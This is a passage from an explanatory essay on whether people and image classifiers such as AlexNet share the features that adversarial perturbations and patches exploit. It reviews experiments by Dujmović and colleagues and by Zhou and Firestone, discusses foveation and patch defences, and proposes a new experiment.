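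People and networks still agreed more often than they would if people were guessing. To find out why, Dujmović and colleagues changed the answer choices. For example, AlexNet had classified a glowing orange curve as a volcano. One group of participants chose between "volcano" and three random labels, and another chose between "volcano", "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp", all of which can contain a similar orange shape. Across ten such pictures, agreement was 49.8% with random alternatives and 28.5% with similar ones, while guessing would give 25%.

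Dujmović and colleagues conclude that people made educated guesses from general features such as colour. The network, by contrast, was more than 99% confident even with all 1,000 classes available. They also produced noise-like images on which people agreed with AlexNet and ResNet-18 no more often than chance. Even on patterns that ten networks classified almost unanimously, people rarely agreed with the networks if the alternatives were similar.

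This is good evidence against a general match between people and networks. The low agreement with similar alternatives is less conclusive, because Dujmović and colleagues chose labels that looked plausible to them as human observers. People may have seen the same orange curve as the network and thought it fit four things equally well. People and networks would then differ in how strongly each detail favours one class over another, not in which details they detect.

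### People looking at patches

One of Zhou and Firestone's experiments comes close to the case of the banana. They showed people photographs from Karmon and colleagues with a small patch in the bottom right corner, such as a subway train that Inception-v3 had classified as a milk can. For each photograph, participants chose between the machine's label and a random label from another picture, with five example photographs for each. Average agreement was 73.5%, and people chose the machine's label more often than the alternative for all 22 photographs. (Dujmović and colleagues' count implies that each participant saw only ten.)

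If people either recognised the target in the patch or guessed, 73.5% agreement would mean that they recognised it 47% of the time and guessed correctly on half of the remaining 53%. The real share may be lower, because the example photographs could have helped people match a colour or a texture without recognising anything, and Dujmović and colleagues didn't repeat this experiment with similar alternatives. Still, many of these patches evidently contain something that people can associate with the target class.

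But "subway train" was not among the options, so the experiment doesn't show whether the patch would outweigh the train for a person. The other patch experiments described here don't show this either. Doan and colleagues asked people whether flower patches looked natural, not what the patched pictures showed. It is reasonable to assume that people are immune to patches, but this is mostly untested.

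Ordinary photographs of the target class influenced networks much less than optimised patches did, but people would presumably recognise a toaster in a photograph at least as easily as in the patch. The patch's additional strength must therefore come from something that affects networks more than people, even if both can detect the toaster-like parts.

### How fair is the comparison?

People usually move their eyes across a picture, while a classifier receives the whole picture once. Luo, Boix and colleagues imitated eye movement by applying a network to one region of the picture at a time, a method they call foveation after the fovea, the part of the retina with the sharpest vision. For faint perturbations, a crop that contained the object restored almost all of the lost accuracy. Their explanation is that training teaches a network to recognise objects at different sizes and positions,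 but the perturbation's effect does not carry over to new sizes and positions in the same way, so cropping and enlarging the picture weakens it.

Luo, Boix and colleagues calculated perturbations that took one crop of the image into account. This didn't make the perturbations much more effective, because a different crop could restore the classifier's accuracy.

Universal patches are harder to defeat in this way. Brown and colleagues optimised theirs to work at many positions, sizes and rotations, so enlarging the region around the sticker may even strengthen it. A glance helps mainly if it leaves the sticker out, much as *PatchCleanser* restores many answers by covering the patch. Suppose a network looks at five regions and averages the logits. If banana leads by 3.5 in four of them and toaster leads by 4.6 in the fifth, which contains the sticker, banana wins with an average lead of 1.9.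 But if toaster's lead in the fifth region is greater than 14, toaster wins. Several glances therefore protect a classifier only if it also limits how much any one of them can affect the average.

Brief displays keep the eyes still, but people then see the corners of a picture less sharply than the centre, whereas a classifier receives both equally sharply. Human vision is sharpest in the central 5 degrees or so, and the pictures in the experiment by Elsayed and colleagues were 14.2 degrees wide from the viewer's position. In those pictures, a corner patch of the size that Karmon and colleagues used would be 2 degrees wide, with its centre more than 8 degrees from where the viewer is looking. People might ignore such a patch simply because they see it poorly.

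Zhou and Firestone make the related point that people may miss faint perturbations because their eyesight is limited, not because they recognise objects differently. Dujmović and colleagues reply that limited eyesight can't be the main reason, since networks also fail on objects with changed colours or at unusual angles, and people can see those changes clearly. This objection is convincing for large patches, which anyone can see.

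People and classifiers also differ in the answers they can give. A person can report a banana beside a sticker with a toaster-like pattern on it. An ImageNet classifier has to choose one label, and none of its classes means "a picture of a toaster". Zhou and Firestone compare this distinction to the way a cloud can look like a dog without appearing to be one. People can make the distinction, but the network can only return the label that fits best.

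However, small patches also made object detectors, which can report several objects at once, miss objects elsewhere in the picture, so the restriction to one label doesn't explain everything. A person listing the objects in a picture would add the sticker and still report the banana.

Human judgement also determines which answers count as correct. Elsayed and colleagues count an answer as wrong if it differs from the label that people gave the clean picture, and assume that their perturbations are too small to change the true class. If we define the right answer as whatever people say about the patched photograph, then people are immune to the patch by definition. Brief displays avoid this problem, because we can compare a person's hurried answer with the one they give after a longer look.

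Dujmović and colleagues believe that people and current networks recognise objects in fundamentally different ways. Zhou and Firestone think there is a meaningful overlap in the features that people and networks can use, and that differences in the task partly hide it. For noise-like images, the evidence favours Dujmović and colleagues. For visible patches, both groups could be partly right, because people can often associate the pattern with its target but may give it far less weight than a network does.

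An experiment could separate these explanations by briefly showing people photographs with the patch near the centre of their gaze and asking them to choose the class from options that include the true one. The controls would be the same patch upside down and an ordinary photograph of the target. If people and networks share the relevant features, people should wrongly choose the target more often when the patch is upright than when it is upside down. If the patch depends on features that only networks use, people should choose the target no more often with the upright patch than with the upside-down one, and the ordinary photograph should influence them more than either.
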